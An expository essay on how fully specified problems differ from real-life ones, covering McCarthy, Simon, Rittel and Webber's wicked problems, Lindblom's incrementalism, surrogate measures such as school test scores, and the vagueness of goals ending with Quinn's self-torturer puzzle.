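# Why real-life problems resist full specification, and how surrogate measures stand in for final success

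## What a fully specified problem would contain

A problem is fully specified when a fixed procedure lets anyone check whether a proposed solution succeeds and which of two solutions is better. Long division and sudoku meet this standard. People choosing a career or running a hospital face problems that don't, but they still have to decide what to try and when to stop. Several fields have developed theories of how they do so. Computer scientists needed one because a machine works only from complete instructions. Economists and philosophers study rational choice, which assumes some way to tell better options from worse ones. Psychologists took up the subject because employers and colleges wanted to know which applicants would succeed but had trouble defining success.

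A doctor treating high blood pressure wants to prevent strokes, but strokes come years later or never, so the doctor watches the blood pressure. To judge whether a stand-in like this works well or badly, we need a clear idea of what it stands in for, so this section begins with the ideal case of a completely specified problem. A complete *specification* is a statement of the problem that settles which solutions succeed and which are better.

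### A test that a machine could run

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the funding request that gave artificial intelligence its name, contains one of the clearest definitions of a fully specified problem. It calls a problem well-defined if a mechanical test can show whether a proposed answer is valid. The definition doesn't require anyone to know how to find an answer, or even whether one exists.

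McCarthy, who had been working on the idea since 1952, required in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956) that the test confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. Given an incorrect solution, the test could either reject it in finitely many steps or run for ever. Any such test could run on a Turing machine, an idealised computer, so solving a well-defined problem amounts to running a computation backwards. Given a function *f* that some machine computes and a desired output *r*, the task is to find an input *n* for which *f*(*n*) = *r*. For example, inverting the multiplication of 89 by 97 means starting with 8,633 and finding two whole numbers above 1 that have that product.

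A general method for this is to try every number. To avoid getting stuck on a computation that never halts, the machine runs a few steps on the first candidates, then a few more on those and on some new ones, and so on. This procedure finds a solution if one exists but otherwise runs forever, and no machine can detect every case in which there is no solution. McCarthy compared the method to looking for a proof by checking "in some order all possible English essays".

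Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), adopted the definition and called all such problems trivial in one sense, since a blind search through every possibility would eventually find any solution that exists. But he put a full search of checkers at about 10⁴⁰ move choices and of chess at about 10¹²⁰, and thought a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy could not finish the chess search in any reasonable time. So a problem can be perfectly specified and still be hopeless to solve in practice. McCarthy (1982) recalled writing the 1956 paper to clarify the meaning of "problem". The paper's method for solving problems used no knowledge beyond the test itself, and McCarthy had not thought it promising even at the time.

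### Simon's six conditions

A test settles whether an answer is right, but finding the answer also requires a way to describe the current situation and what each move would do. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, gathered the requirements people had proposed over the years into six conditions for a *well-structured problem*. He thought a formal definition was impossible and offered the conditions as a list that a problem can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

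A puzzle that Simon mentioned in passing shows what the conditions require. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people and cannot cross empty. If the cannibals on either bank outnumber any missionaries there, they eat the missionaries.

1. *There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.* A clerk who had never seen the puzzle could replay a list of crossings with six counters and see whether it breaks a rule and whether everyone ends up across.
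2. *Some scheme of description, which Simon called a problem space, covers the starting state, the goal state and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way.* Here it is enough to record how many missionaries and how many cannibals are on the near bank, and which side the boat is on. That gives 32 combinations, of which 16 can arise in legal play.
3. *The scheme also represents the moves, including illegal ones that the solver may want to consider.* Only five boatloads are possible: one or two missionaries, one or two cannibals, or one of each. A solver can write down a crossing that would strand a missionary with two cannibals, and then reject it.
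4. *Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more such schemes.* In the puzzle there is little to learn beyond which states lead to which. This condition is harder to meet than it looks: Simon pointed out that a logician who finds a proof by analogy with some other proof has already stepped outside the original scheme.
5. *If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the description of what each move does matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.* The river is imaginary, so the boat never leaks.
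6. *All of this takes only practicable amounts of computation and search.* Sixteen states fit on a sheet of paper, and the shortest solution takes eleven crossings.

Simon's last condition is stricter than McCarthy's view, which accepted any finite number of steps. Under Simon's condition, whether a problem is well structured depends on the solver, so the same problem may be well structured for a fast computer but not for a person with a pencil.

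### Passing a test and being better

Any legal sequence that lands all six on the far bank solves the puzzle. A solver who undoes one crossing and then repeats it takes thirteen crossings and still passes, as does one who takes eleven. Asking for the shortest sequence sets a different problem, one that ranks solutions instead of passing or failing them, and the answer is harder to check. Replaying eleven crossings is enough to show that they work, but proving that they are the fewest possible requires ruling out every shorter route. This is easy with sixteen states and infeasible in chess.

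McCarthy ended the 1956 paper with this difficulty. He wrote that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined, and gave the example of a problem that has more or less satisfactory answers but no way to decide, in a reasonable time, whether the current answer can be improved.

A ranking can also exist without a pass mark. Minsky imagined a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two attempts. By itself it defines no goal, because it doesn't mark any attempt as good enough. But if its choices are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, it at least defines progress, and a programmer can give the machine a time limit and ask for the best it can do.

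Turning a ranking into a test requires a threshold. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon gave the example of a person selling a house who treats $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon defended this test, even though a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, because the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next and so may never get to choose between the two. A seller who knew the probability of every future offer could calculate the best threshold. On any day, the lowest price worth accepting equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Hardly anyone knows these probabilities, but a seller without them can start with a high threshold and adjust it as offers come in.

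Simon compared this with the distinction between feasible and optimal plans in linear programming, a mathematical method of planning. A feasible plan keeps within given limits, such as the available workforce and steel-making capacity. An optimal plan is the feasible one with the highest pay-off. If the planner requires only that the pay-off exceed a set amount, that requirement is one more limit to check, and the planner doesn't need to know whether a better plan exists. Optimising, however, requires a complete ordering of the pay-offs.

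### When a ranking can become a number

Formally, the ranking must be *complete* and *transitive*. It is complete if, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a questionnaire in which a person states, for every pair of options, which one they prefer or that the two are equally desirable. Completeness means that the person answers every question, and transitivity means that the answers are consistent with one another.

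A ranking of a finite list of options can be represented by numbers exactly when it has these two properties. If it has them, the lowest-ranked option and any that tie with it get 1, the lowest of those remaining get 2, and so on until every option has a number. One option is then at least as good as another exactly when its number is at least as high. Conversely, any ranking that numbers reproduce must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is.

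Osborne and Rubinstein apply this to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a viewer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The seat in row *r* and column *c* gets the number 50*r* − *c* + 1, which runs from 1 at the front right to 2,000 at the back left, so choosing the best seat means maximising this number.

Economists call such a number a utility. It records only the order of the options, so seat 2,000 is not twice as good as seat 1,000. Averages are meaningless too, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four options unchanged but raises the second gamble's average to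 5, so that gamble now looks better. Adding or averaging scores therefore requires further information about how much better one option is than another.

Some infinite sets of options are an exception. Numbers still work if the options can be listed one after another without end, as Dean proves in *Utility Maximization 2*. But suppose the cinema had a row for every real number between 0 and 1, and a seat in each row for every such number, and the viewer still compared rows first and used columns only to break ties. The ranking would be complete and transitive, but no assignment of numbers could represent it. Each row would need its own stretch of the number line, from its worst seat to its best. These stretches could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there would not be enough fractions for all the rows.

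Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person's preferences must have these properties. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and yet A better than C should be willing to swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending up with what they started with and less money. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. A reasonable person might neither prefer one outcome nor consider them equally good.

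Actual preferences are less orderly than either axiom requires. Osborne and Rubinstein asked roughly 1,300 people 36 questions about pairs of holiday packages, and only 15% of the responses never violated transitivity. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter were inconsistent on a set in which two of the three packages were the same weekend in Paris with the details listed in a different order. People who notice such inconsistencies tend to be embarrassed and change their answers, so the survey is better evidence of how people answer long questionnaires than of which preferences they would stand by.

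Preferences can also form a cycle when no one has made a mistake. Suppose three criteria each rank three options from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Someone who always follows the majority of the criteria will put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Goal, criterion, measure and surrogate

A number to maximise is useful only if it tracks what someone wants, and everyday speech does not clearly distinguish the terms involved. The *goal* is the state of affairs someone wants to bring about. A *criterion* is the test of whether a solution succeeds, or is better than another. A *measure* is a procedure that turns observations into a score. The *true outcome* is the result that finally matters, and the *final evaluation* is the judgement of success based on it. A *surrogate* is a measure, available earlier or more cheaply, that people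 use in place of the true outcome.

In the river puzzle these nearly coincide, since the final evaluation takes a minute with six counters. But a solver halfway through can't yet make that evaluation and may use a surrogate, most obviously the number of people already across. This count misleads at one point, after the fifth crossing of the shortest solution. Four people are then on the far bank, and every safe return trip takes two of them back, so a solver who refuses to let the count fall by two will never finish.

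Minsky ran into the general difficulty when describing how a machine might sort problems by the method that would solve them. The ideal sorting depends on whether the method eventually works, but the machine has to sort the problem before trying the method. Designers therefore use practical approximations, "usually with some risk of error". Simon used chess as an example. The best move is well defined in principle, but a program has to pick the move that scores highest on an approximate evaluation of the position, and in 1973 that move could be far from the one that would win. Programs now play better than any human, but their scores, though much more accurate, are still only predictions of who will win.

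Applied psychologists use this vocabulary differently. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, treat criteria as measures that attempt to capture how people differ in their behaviour at work. Psychologists call something closer to the true outcome the *ultimate criterion*. *Criterion Measurement and Personnel Judgments* (1961) describes a sequence in which the psychologist starts with an idea of the problem, forms a fuzzy concept of an ultimate criterion, and then looks for data.

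*Procedures in employment psychology* (1926), an early handbook by Walter Bingham and Max Freyd, lists some of the data an employer might find: quantity and quality of output, rate of advancement, and length of service. An employer can put a number on each and use it to check whether a hiring test predicted well. But a worker who produces a great deal and leaves within the year does well on output and badly on length of service, and the employer cannot tell from the separate numbers whether the hire was a success.

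### A town that wants a better school

Suppose a town decides that it wants a better school. The goal is vague, because nobody has said what the school should be better at or how much better would be enough. It is long-term, because much of what a school does for its pupils shows only in their adult lives. If parents mean better than the school in the next town, the goal is also comparative, and that school may be improving too. Inspectors, employers and university admissions officers will judge the result by standards that the town does not set. Parts of the goal conflict, because time that pupils who are behind spend on extra reading is no longer available for orchestra. The town may also revise the goal after a few years if it discovers that it cares about something no one mentioned at the start.

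So the town looks at test scores, a surrogate for how well the school is educating its pupils. Scores arrive every year and cost far less than following pupils into middle age. Because they are numbers, they also put every school in the region into a complete and transitive order, but a school with higher scores may not be educating its pupils better. *Procedures in employment psychology* recounts that researchers on college admissions had already met this problem by the 1920s. They first counted students as successful if they earned enough passing marks to stay in their course, but usually found that marks were not a sound enough guide to what the students were accomplishing. They therefore turned to a new and more searching kind of examination.

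## Whether real problems can be made well structured

The town that wants a better school could try to write down its full goal before starting work, or it could fill in the details along the way. Two papers published in 1973, neither of which cites the other, disagree about how well either approach can work. Simon thought that people deal with ill-structured problems by turning them into a series of well-structured ones, using only the kinds of reasoning that computer programs already applied to puzzles. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that social policy problems differ in kind from puzzles and never turn into them. Rittel, who taught design, and Webber, who taught city planning, called these problems *wicked*.

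### Loose ends in logic and chess

Simon began by arguing that even the standard examples of well-structured problems fall short. One example is finding a proof in formal logic, where a mechanical checker can confirm every step. Simon's fourth condition, read strictly, also requires the scheme of description to be fixed in advance, but logicians can step outside it, through proof by analogy and in other ways. To show that "p or not p" is a theorem, they could derive it from axioms, one permitted step at a time, or they could draw up a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the parts of a formula. This formula is true in both rows, so it has a proof. But the table isn't itself a formula, and no rule of inference produces it. A solver who may use only formulas and rules has an enormous space to search, and the theorem-proving programs of the time usually failed on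 difficult theorems. Simon thought that ingenuity, whatever it is, generally means bringing in resources from outside the original scheme.

Besides having to estimate which move is best, chess players can't take a move back. When the opponent replies unexpectedly, the player has a different problem from the one they were working on. Simon concluded that chess is well structured in the small, while a player considers a single move, but ill structured in the large, over a whole game.

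On this view, the world presents people with ill-structured problems, which become well structured only when someone prepares them. Critics of early artificial intelligence had similarly complained that the programmer did the real problem solving by preparing the puzzle, and that the program only completed the solution. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that, if this were right, a person working through a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem, because the preparation would carry over to the rest. Simon still saw some merit in the complaint, since much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. His case therefore depends on showing that familiar methods can also supply the structure.

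### The house, the fugue and the battleship

Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client supplies a budget and a family size or number of rooms, but these don't provide a test of whether a house is good. Nor could anyone list all the structures and materials an architect might consider; Simon's own attempt included geodesic domes, ice and camel hides. Plans and models also predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which he presumably didn't intend.

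For an account of how people cope with this, Simon turned to the psychologist Walter Reitman. *On fugues and functionalism* (Bell, 2020) recounts how, around 1960, Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same theme in turn. The transcript runs to 150 pages. The composer started with one main requirement, that the result be a fugue. Reitman called this an *open constraint*, meaning one that is incompletely specified. Further constraints emerged during the work. At one point the composer tried out a melody to accompany the theme and rejected it for repeating the theme, a test that nobody could have applied before the theme existed. The requirement to write "pianistically", in a way that suited the instrument, also emerged only as the composer tried out particular passages.

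Simon's architect works in the same way. The word "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind plumbing, heating and wiring. For the heating, the architect remembers or looks up that the house should stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and that each square foot of outer surface loses *k* units of heat an hour per degree of difference between inside and outside. The difference is 75 degrees, so a house with *A* square feet of outer surface loses 75*kA* units an hour, and the heating must supply at least that much. A clerk could check any proposed furnace against this figure, although the client's instructions didn't mention it.

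In Simon's model, two processes alternate. One works on the small problem currently in view, much like the General Problem Solver, an early program that compared the current state with the goal and looked for moves that would reduce the difference. The other retrieves requirements, sub-goals and ideas from memory in response to features of the work so far, which changes the problem. New information from the outside world can change it too, as when a robot detects that its surroundings don't match its internal map. Gathering all the relevant knowledge at the start wouldn't help, because the solver can use only a little at a time and would still have to find the right piece at the right moment.

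Simon thought organisations did this too, and quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 description of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords first set out in general terms the speed, range, armour and fighting qualities they wanted. Naval constructors then drew the approximate shape, engineers placed the propellers and funnels, and the ordnance department placed the guns and magazines. Specialists in torpedoes, electricity, signalling, boats and anchors followed, until some fourteen departments had taken part. Each department largely knew how to do its task. Near the end, they generally found that their requirements overlapped and that no ship within the set limits could give everyone the best of everything. They then met to agree on the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value.

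Simon admitted that working piece by piece has a drawback. An architect who settles the heating and later enlarges the windows may undo the earlier solution without noticing. The finished house may then pass every test the architect remembers to apply at the end, but fail others that it passed months before. The architect may never have thought of some requirements. Training helps, because it teaches architects to divide the work where the parts interact least, and the navy's conferences also helped. Even so, the order of the work affects the result. An architect who begins with the façade will produce a different kind of house from one who begins with the rooms.

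### Where the criterion comes from

This explains how people can make progress without a complete criterion better than it explains how they find one. The heating requirement came from memory or a handbook, so someone had already settled it. The departments at the conference had no handbook in which to look up how much armour to give up for another knot of speed. They needed a way to compare how much each loss would reduce the ship's value, and Simon's model doesn't include one. Two architects with the same client but different memories will also test their designs against different lists of requirements, and the model provides no way to determine which list is better.

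Simon had written that the architect's problem "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one. In *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, Dorst (2006) similarly objected that Simon's example doesn't establish this, and that Simon had assumed that only well-structured problems can be solved. The heating calculation suggests that this objection goes too far for some parts of a house, but it is stronger for the house as a whole. Dorst also pointed out that a blurred boundary between two kinds of problem doesn't show that there is only one kind. In a study with Nigel Cross, Dorst had found that designers revised the problem and the solution together until the two matched, rather than fixing the problem first.

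Dorst borrowed an example from Armand Hatchuel, a management scholar, to show what Simon's model leaves out. A group of friends on a Saturday night might look for a good film in town or decide to have a party. They can choose a film from what is showing, but for a party they have to work out what sort they want, find out what they need to learn to hold it, and develop a way of making decisions together. Simon could reply that a party also breaks down into food, music and guests, but the friends could arrange all three and still disagree about whether they had planned a good party.

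Reitman also had doubts about the mechanisms. According to Bell, Reitman first tried to explain the composer's behaviour with early versions of the General Problem Solver, but they couldn't account for important parts of it. He therefore built Argus, a program that could drop one task when an interesting idea about something else came up. By 1973 Simon's model also allowed memory to interrupt the work in progress. Simon's claim that no new mechanisms were needed therefore depends partly on whether such interruptions count as a new mechanism.

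Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, looked for differences in what people do. Goel recorded professional designers thinking aloud for two to three hours. For example, an architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, and a mechanical engineer designed a postal machine to go in it. Goel compared transcripts of three such sessions with two that Newell and Simon had published of students solving a puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. Anyone can check the puzzle's only answer, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

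Explicit deduction accounted for 41% of the students' statements and 1.3% of the designers'. The students stopped when the sum worked, whereas the designers decided for themselves when to stop, based on experience, professional standards and what they thought the client expected. Designers also tried to change the assignment to fit solutions they already knew. Goel explained this by the kind of rules involved. An architect who talks a client into renovating the old house is still doing an architect's job, whereas someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess.

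Goel's results also bear on the drawback that Simon admitted. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts, with 1,122 possible connections between them, and considered about 83. One of the students divided the sum into its six columns and made 6 of 30 possible connections, a much higher proportion. In the sum, a carried digit forces a change in the next column. Goel thought designers could choose which connections to attend to because few of them are logically necessary. That makes a large design manageable, but it also makes it easy for an architect to overlook a connection that matters.

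The sample is small, and the study compares experienced professionals with undergraduates, so some of the difference may come from expertise. Goel also conceded that the two groups were hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and moves, the level at which Simon's theory describes thinking. The differences appeared only in the larger pattern of the work. So the evidence is compatible with both Simon's view that familiar mental steps suffice and the critics' view that designers supply standards the problem doesn't contain.

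### Ten properties of wicked problems

Rittel and Webber wanted to explain why the public had turned against planners, teachers and other professionals despite achievements such as paved streets, clean water and sewers. They thought these professions had done well while people agreed on what needed fixing, but had then wrongly assumed that the same methods would work on crime or poverty. Their examples of ordinary, or *tame*, problems included solving an equation and forcing checkmate in five moves. Simon's doubts about chess mostly concerned whole games, so the checkmate example conflicts with his view less than it seems to.

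They listed ten properties of wicked problems, in no particular order. The table below groups them by what each rules out and keeps the original numbers.

| What a wicked problem lacks | Rittel and Webber's properties |
|---|---|
| A settled statement of the problem | There is no definitive formulation (1). Every problem can be considered a symptom of another (8). People can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy (9). |
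| A known set of options | Nobody can list all the possible solutions or permissible moves (6). |
| A test of success | There is no rule for when to stop (2). Solutions are good or bad, not true or false (3). There is no immediate or ultimate test (4). |
| A safe way to learn | Every attempt has lasting consequences (5). Every problem is essentially unique (7). The planner has no right to be wrong (10). |

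Rittel and Webber's main example of a problem without a settled statement was poverty. Suppose a planner defines poverty as low income and asks what causes it. If the cause is a weak economy, the remedy is economic policy. If people lack skills, the problem now includes the schools, and the planner has to ask what is wrong with those. If the cause is poor mental health, the remedy is better services, which may mean more community centres or better-trained therapists in the existing ones. At each step, when the planner identifies a cause, they also identify where to intervene. Rittel and Webber inferred that a planner could describe the problem fully only by first listing every conceivable solution, and that finding the problem is "the same thing as finding the solution".

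The example supports a weaker conclusion. A government can define poverty as an income below a certain line, count the households under it, and check later whether the number has fallen. It then has a criterion before it knows the cause, just as a proof checker can exist before anyone knows how to find the proof. Someone can also decide that therapists need better training without knowing how to train them. Rittel and Webber have a better argument about the choice of the line. Cash payments can lift a household above it straight away, but people who think poverty also consists of bad health or a lack of political skills won't accept that the payments have solved the problem.

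Their discussion of crime shows how evidence can fail to settle such disagreements. Suppose a city blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Arrests rise, and offences rise too, but slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Supporters can point to the arrests, or say that crime would otherwise have risen faster, or that the policy needs more time. Nobody can rerun those years without the extra officers. The list of possible remedies is also open-ended. Rittel and Webber asked whether the city should disarm the police, repeal the laws that create certain crimes, or give would-be thieves free goods.

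On the test of success, they observed that a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out. The consequences continue for years, and many people are entitled to judge them, but none has the authority to set rules for deciding who is right. Planners also can't easily learn by trial. A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, and an experimental curriculum affects its pupils into adult life. A subway plan that worked in San Francisco may fail in a similar city whose commuters have different habits. Planners are also liable for the harm they do, whereas scientists don't blame a colleague whose hypothesis later fails.

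Rittel and Webber accepted that mathematical optimisation works once someone has set the limits and chosen a measure of performance, but they regarded those choices as the wicked part of the problem and probably the more important part. Simon had also said that structuring takes up much of the work, so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. They still disagree about what the structuring consists of. Simon's architect retrieves requirements from memory, whereas Rittel and Webber's planners argue about them with people who want different things, and an image of the problem and its solution gradually emerges from the argument. Rittel and Webber thought that replacing the contending groups with experts wouldn't settle the matter, because the experts would be promoting their own idea of a good society. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas*,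 observe that many later writers on public administration took up wicked problems but paid hardly any attention to the planning dilemmas behind them.

### A separate kind of problem, or a matter of degree

Rittel and Webber never said whether a problem must have all ten properties to be wicked. Their own examples suggest that the properties don't always occur together. A city that lays its sewers in the wrong place can't easily undo the mistake, and the engineers are answerable for it, yet Rittel and Webber considered sewers a relatively easy problem. Reitman's fugue had no definitive formulation, no complete list of solutions and no rule for when to stop, but the composer could cross out a bad passage without harming anyone. Requiring all ten properties would therefore exclude the fugue, while requiring only a few might include even the sewers.

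The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos make this kind of criticism in *The wicked, wicked problems*. They call the list a hodgepodge of truisms, general features of decision-making and confused points, and say that it makes either every societal problem wicked or almost none, depending on how broadly it is read. They also think Rittel and Webber contrasted planning with a caricature of science, since natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and lack clear tests of a solution. For instance, climate researchers who model how much the planet will eventually warm have technical disagreements with moral and political consequences.

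Arrhenius and Roussos's other example is the work of Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, economists who study ways of reducing poverty through field experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers offer a programme to some randomly chosen villages or schools and compare them with the rest. Such experiments are a good answer to the claim that planners can't learn by trial and error, at least for programmes that a government can try out in some places first. They also make excuses like "crime would have risen faster" harder to defend, because the comparison group shows roughly what would have happened otherwise. But researchers have to choose an outcome to measure before they begin, and people can accept that a programme raised incomes while still disagreeing about whether income was the right thing to raise.

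Robert Hoppe and Nick Turnbull, who study policymaking, reject the idea of a separate class of wicked problems. Their paper *The politicality of problem structuring* defines a problem as a gap that someone sees between how things are and how they ought to be. A problem is structured when certainty about the relevant facts and agreement about values are both high, unstructured when both are low, and moderately structured when only one is high. Its type can change as people learn, bargain or change their minds. Hoppe and Turnbull count Simon as an ally because he also regarded well-structured problems as ill-structured ones that someone had already worked on.

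Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco propose a similar scheme, based on how complex the system is and how much the people involved differ in values, knowledge and power. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) summarises it with examples from the Covid-19 pandemic. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown was fairly simple and fairly uncontested. Allocating hospital resources was complex but less contested, while rules on remote work were easier to understand but contested. Planning for the pandemic's effects on mental health was both complex and contested.

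Schemes like these are more useful than the single label because a government can use them to work out what sort of help it needs. More modelling might improve the allocation of hospital beds, but it won't by itself reconcile people who want different things from a policy on remote work. Agreement on a criterion doesn't prove that the criterion is good. Hoppe and Turnbull warn that those in power can make a problem look well structured by suppressing other views of it. If the town council declares that a better school means higher test scores, and parents who disagree have no say, officials will have a definite criterion to apply, but the parents' objections will remain unanswered.

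### Acting in small steps

Long before this debate, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) described in *The science of "muddling" through* how officials act without settling such questions. He imagined an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. A fully rational administrator would list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of the others. The administrator would then compare all possible policies, from strict central control of the economy to the removal of all public controls. No one has the information or the time for this, so a real administrator might aim to keep prices level, allow for one or two other goals such as full employment, and ignore the rest for the moment.

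The administrator would also consider few policies. As Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains, officials who use what Lindblom called the *branch* method usually look only at policies that differ slightly from the current one. The *root* method starts from first principles and requires officials to clarify their values before they compare policies. Under the branch method, they choose values and policies together, according to *Muddling Through*, the University of Utah's notes on Lindblom's article. The branch method, which became known as *incrementalism*, can therefore work without agreed goals. One official may care most about jobs and another about savings, and both may still prefer a small rise in interest rates to no change. Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke later argued that policymakers are moved more by the problems they want to escape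 than by the goals they aspire to.

Rittel and Webber objected that small improvements can add up to a worse result. An office that computerises its procedures may save money and run more smoothly. But the new system also makes the existing organisation more expensive to change, and the people who control the information may use their new power to resist reform. That makes a larger problem harder to solve. The same thing can happen in a problem with a definite goal, as with the solver of the river puzzle who won't take two people back.

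Rittel and Webber advised tackling a problem at as high a level as possible, but they acknowledged that a broader problem is harder to do anything about and that no rule of logic determines the right level. So a planner who takes their objection seriously still can't tell in advance which small steps will do harm. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, distinguishes Lindblom's critique of comprehensive analysis from the argument for using small steps instead, and finds that the critique has held up well. The computerised office counts only against the argument for small steps, and gives no reason to think that officials could carry out the full analysis.

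Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, side more strongly with Lindblom. They think the policy sciences already had better accounts of public problems than Rittel and Webber's, and they recommend that practitioners break a disputed problem into smaller questions, find partial answers that people can act on, and negotiate over the remaining differences. In this bargaining, which they call *partisan adjustment*, each side can pursue its own aims while making allowance for the others. The sides can reach decisions without a shared criterion, although groups with little bargaining power may do badly.

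Rittel and Webber's point about lasting consequences also gives planners a reason to prefer small steps. A town that tries a new reading programme in two classes will learn something before it commits every pupil, and can drop the programme if it fails. The computerised office is a harder case because the system was easy to install but would be expensive to remove. An incrementalist therefore needs to consider what each step would cost to reverse, as well as how far it departs from current policy.

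## Vague goals: success without a sharp boundary

The goal of making a school better has no sharp boundary between success and failure. Suppose a town tries out a reading programme. Hardly anyone would say the school has become better if its pupils now read a week ahead of last year's, but nearly everyone would if they read two years ahead. For some gains in between, perhaps two or three months, well-informed parents may hesitate. Further testing won't help them, because they already know how much the pupils have gained.

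### Borderline cases

Philosophers usually define a *vague* term as one with borderline cases, where the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall. No investigation could settle whether he is tall. The borderline region usually has no sharp boundaries either, so people who agree that some heights are borderline may be unable to say where the borderline heights begin.

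Other defects in a goal look like vagueness but need different remedies. "A better school" is *ambiguous* if it could mean a better building or better teaching, and the council can clear this up by saying which it meant. It can't settle a borderline case that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, but a council that has chosen better teaching still hasn't decided how much better. A goal can also be *general* without being vague, just as "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases. And a council that set an exact target last year but has lost the minutes has a sharp goal but doesn't know what it is.

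Some terms cause no trouble until something unforeseen happens. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we should say about a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. He called this potential for vagueness *open texture*, a phrase the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed. In an example that Fuller (1958) discusses in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but Hart asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. According to Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart was less concerned with words than with having judges apply rules in a way that leaves them discretion. Similarly, a council that promised better school attendance before anyone taught by video hadn't decided whether a pupil who follows lessons from home counts as attending.

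Vague terms give rise to the *sorites paradox*, or paradox of the heap. A one-day-old human is a child. Anyone who is a child one day is still a child the next. After enough steps, it follows that a person 36,500 days old is a child. To avoid this conclusion, we apparently have to say that childhood has a last day. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, accept that it does and that we can't know which day it is. On their view, vagueness is a kind of ignorance that no inquiry could remove.

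### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) turns this pattern into a problem about choice. A person wears a device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (excruciating). Once a week, the wearer can compare all the settings and then move up by one to collect $10,000. They can never permanently move back down. Neighbouring settings feel so alike that the wearer can't reliably tell them apart.

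At every setting, moving up one brings $10,000 and an increase in pain too small to notice, so moving up looks obviously right. But someone who reasons this way every week will, after about nineteen years, have $10 million and be in agony. They would gladly give back all the money to return to setting 0.

The wearer therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers can represent them. According to the money-pump argument, such cycles are irrational, but the preferences in this one seem ordinary. Most people would take $10,000 for a difference they can't feel, and most would refuse any sum for a life of agony.

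Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that the wearer is looking for the point where bearable pain ends, but also has to judge at each setting whether the money makes up for the increase in pain.

### Whether a best setting exists

Defenders of standard rational choice theory reply that at least one of the weekly preferences must be mistaken. They begin by arguing that the differences in pain can't all be undetectable. Suppose the wearer couldn't tell neighbouring settings apart even by comparing each of them with a third. Settings 0 and 1 would feel the same, and since comparing 1 and 2 with 0 couldn't reveal a difference between them, 0 and 2 would feel the same too. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that 0 and 1,000 feel the same.

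The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a way to reveal the differences between settings. The wearer tries the settings repeatedly, in different orders, and describes the pain each time. The wearer might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. A wearer who knows these figures should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting.

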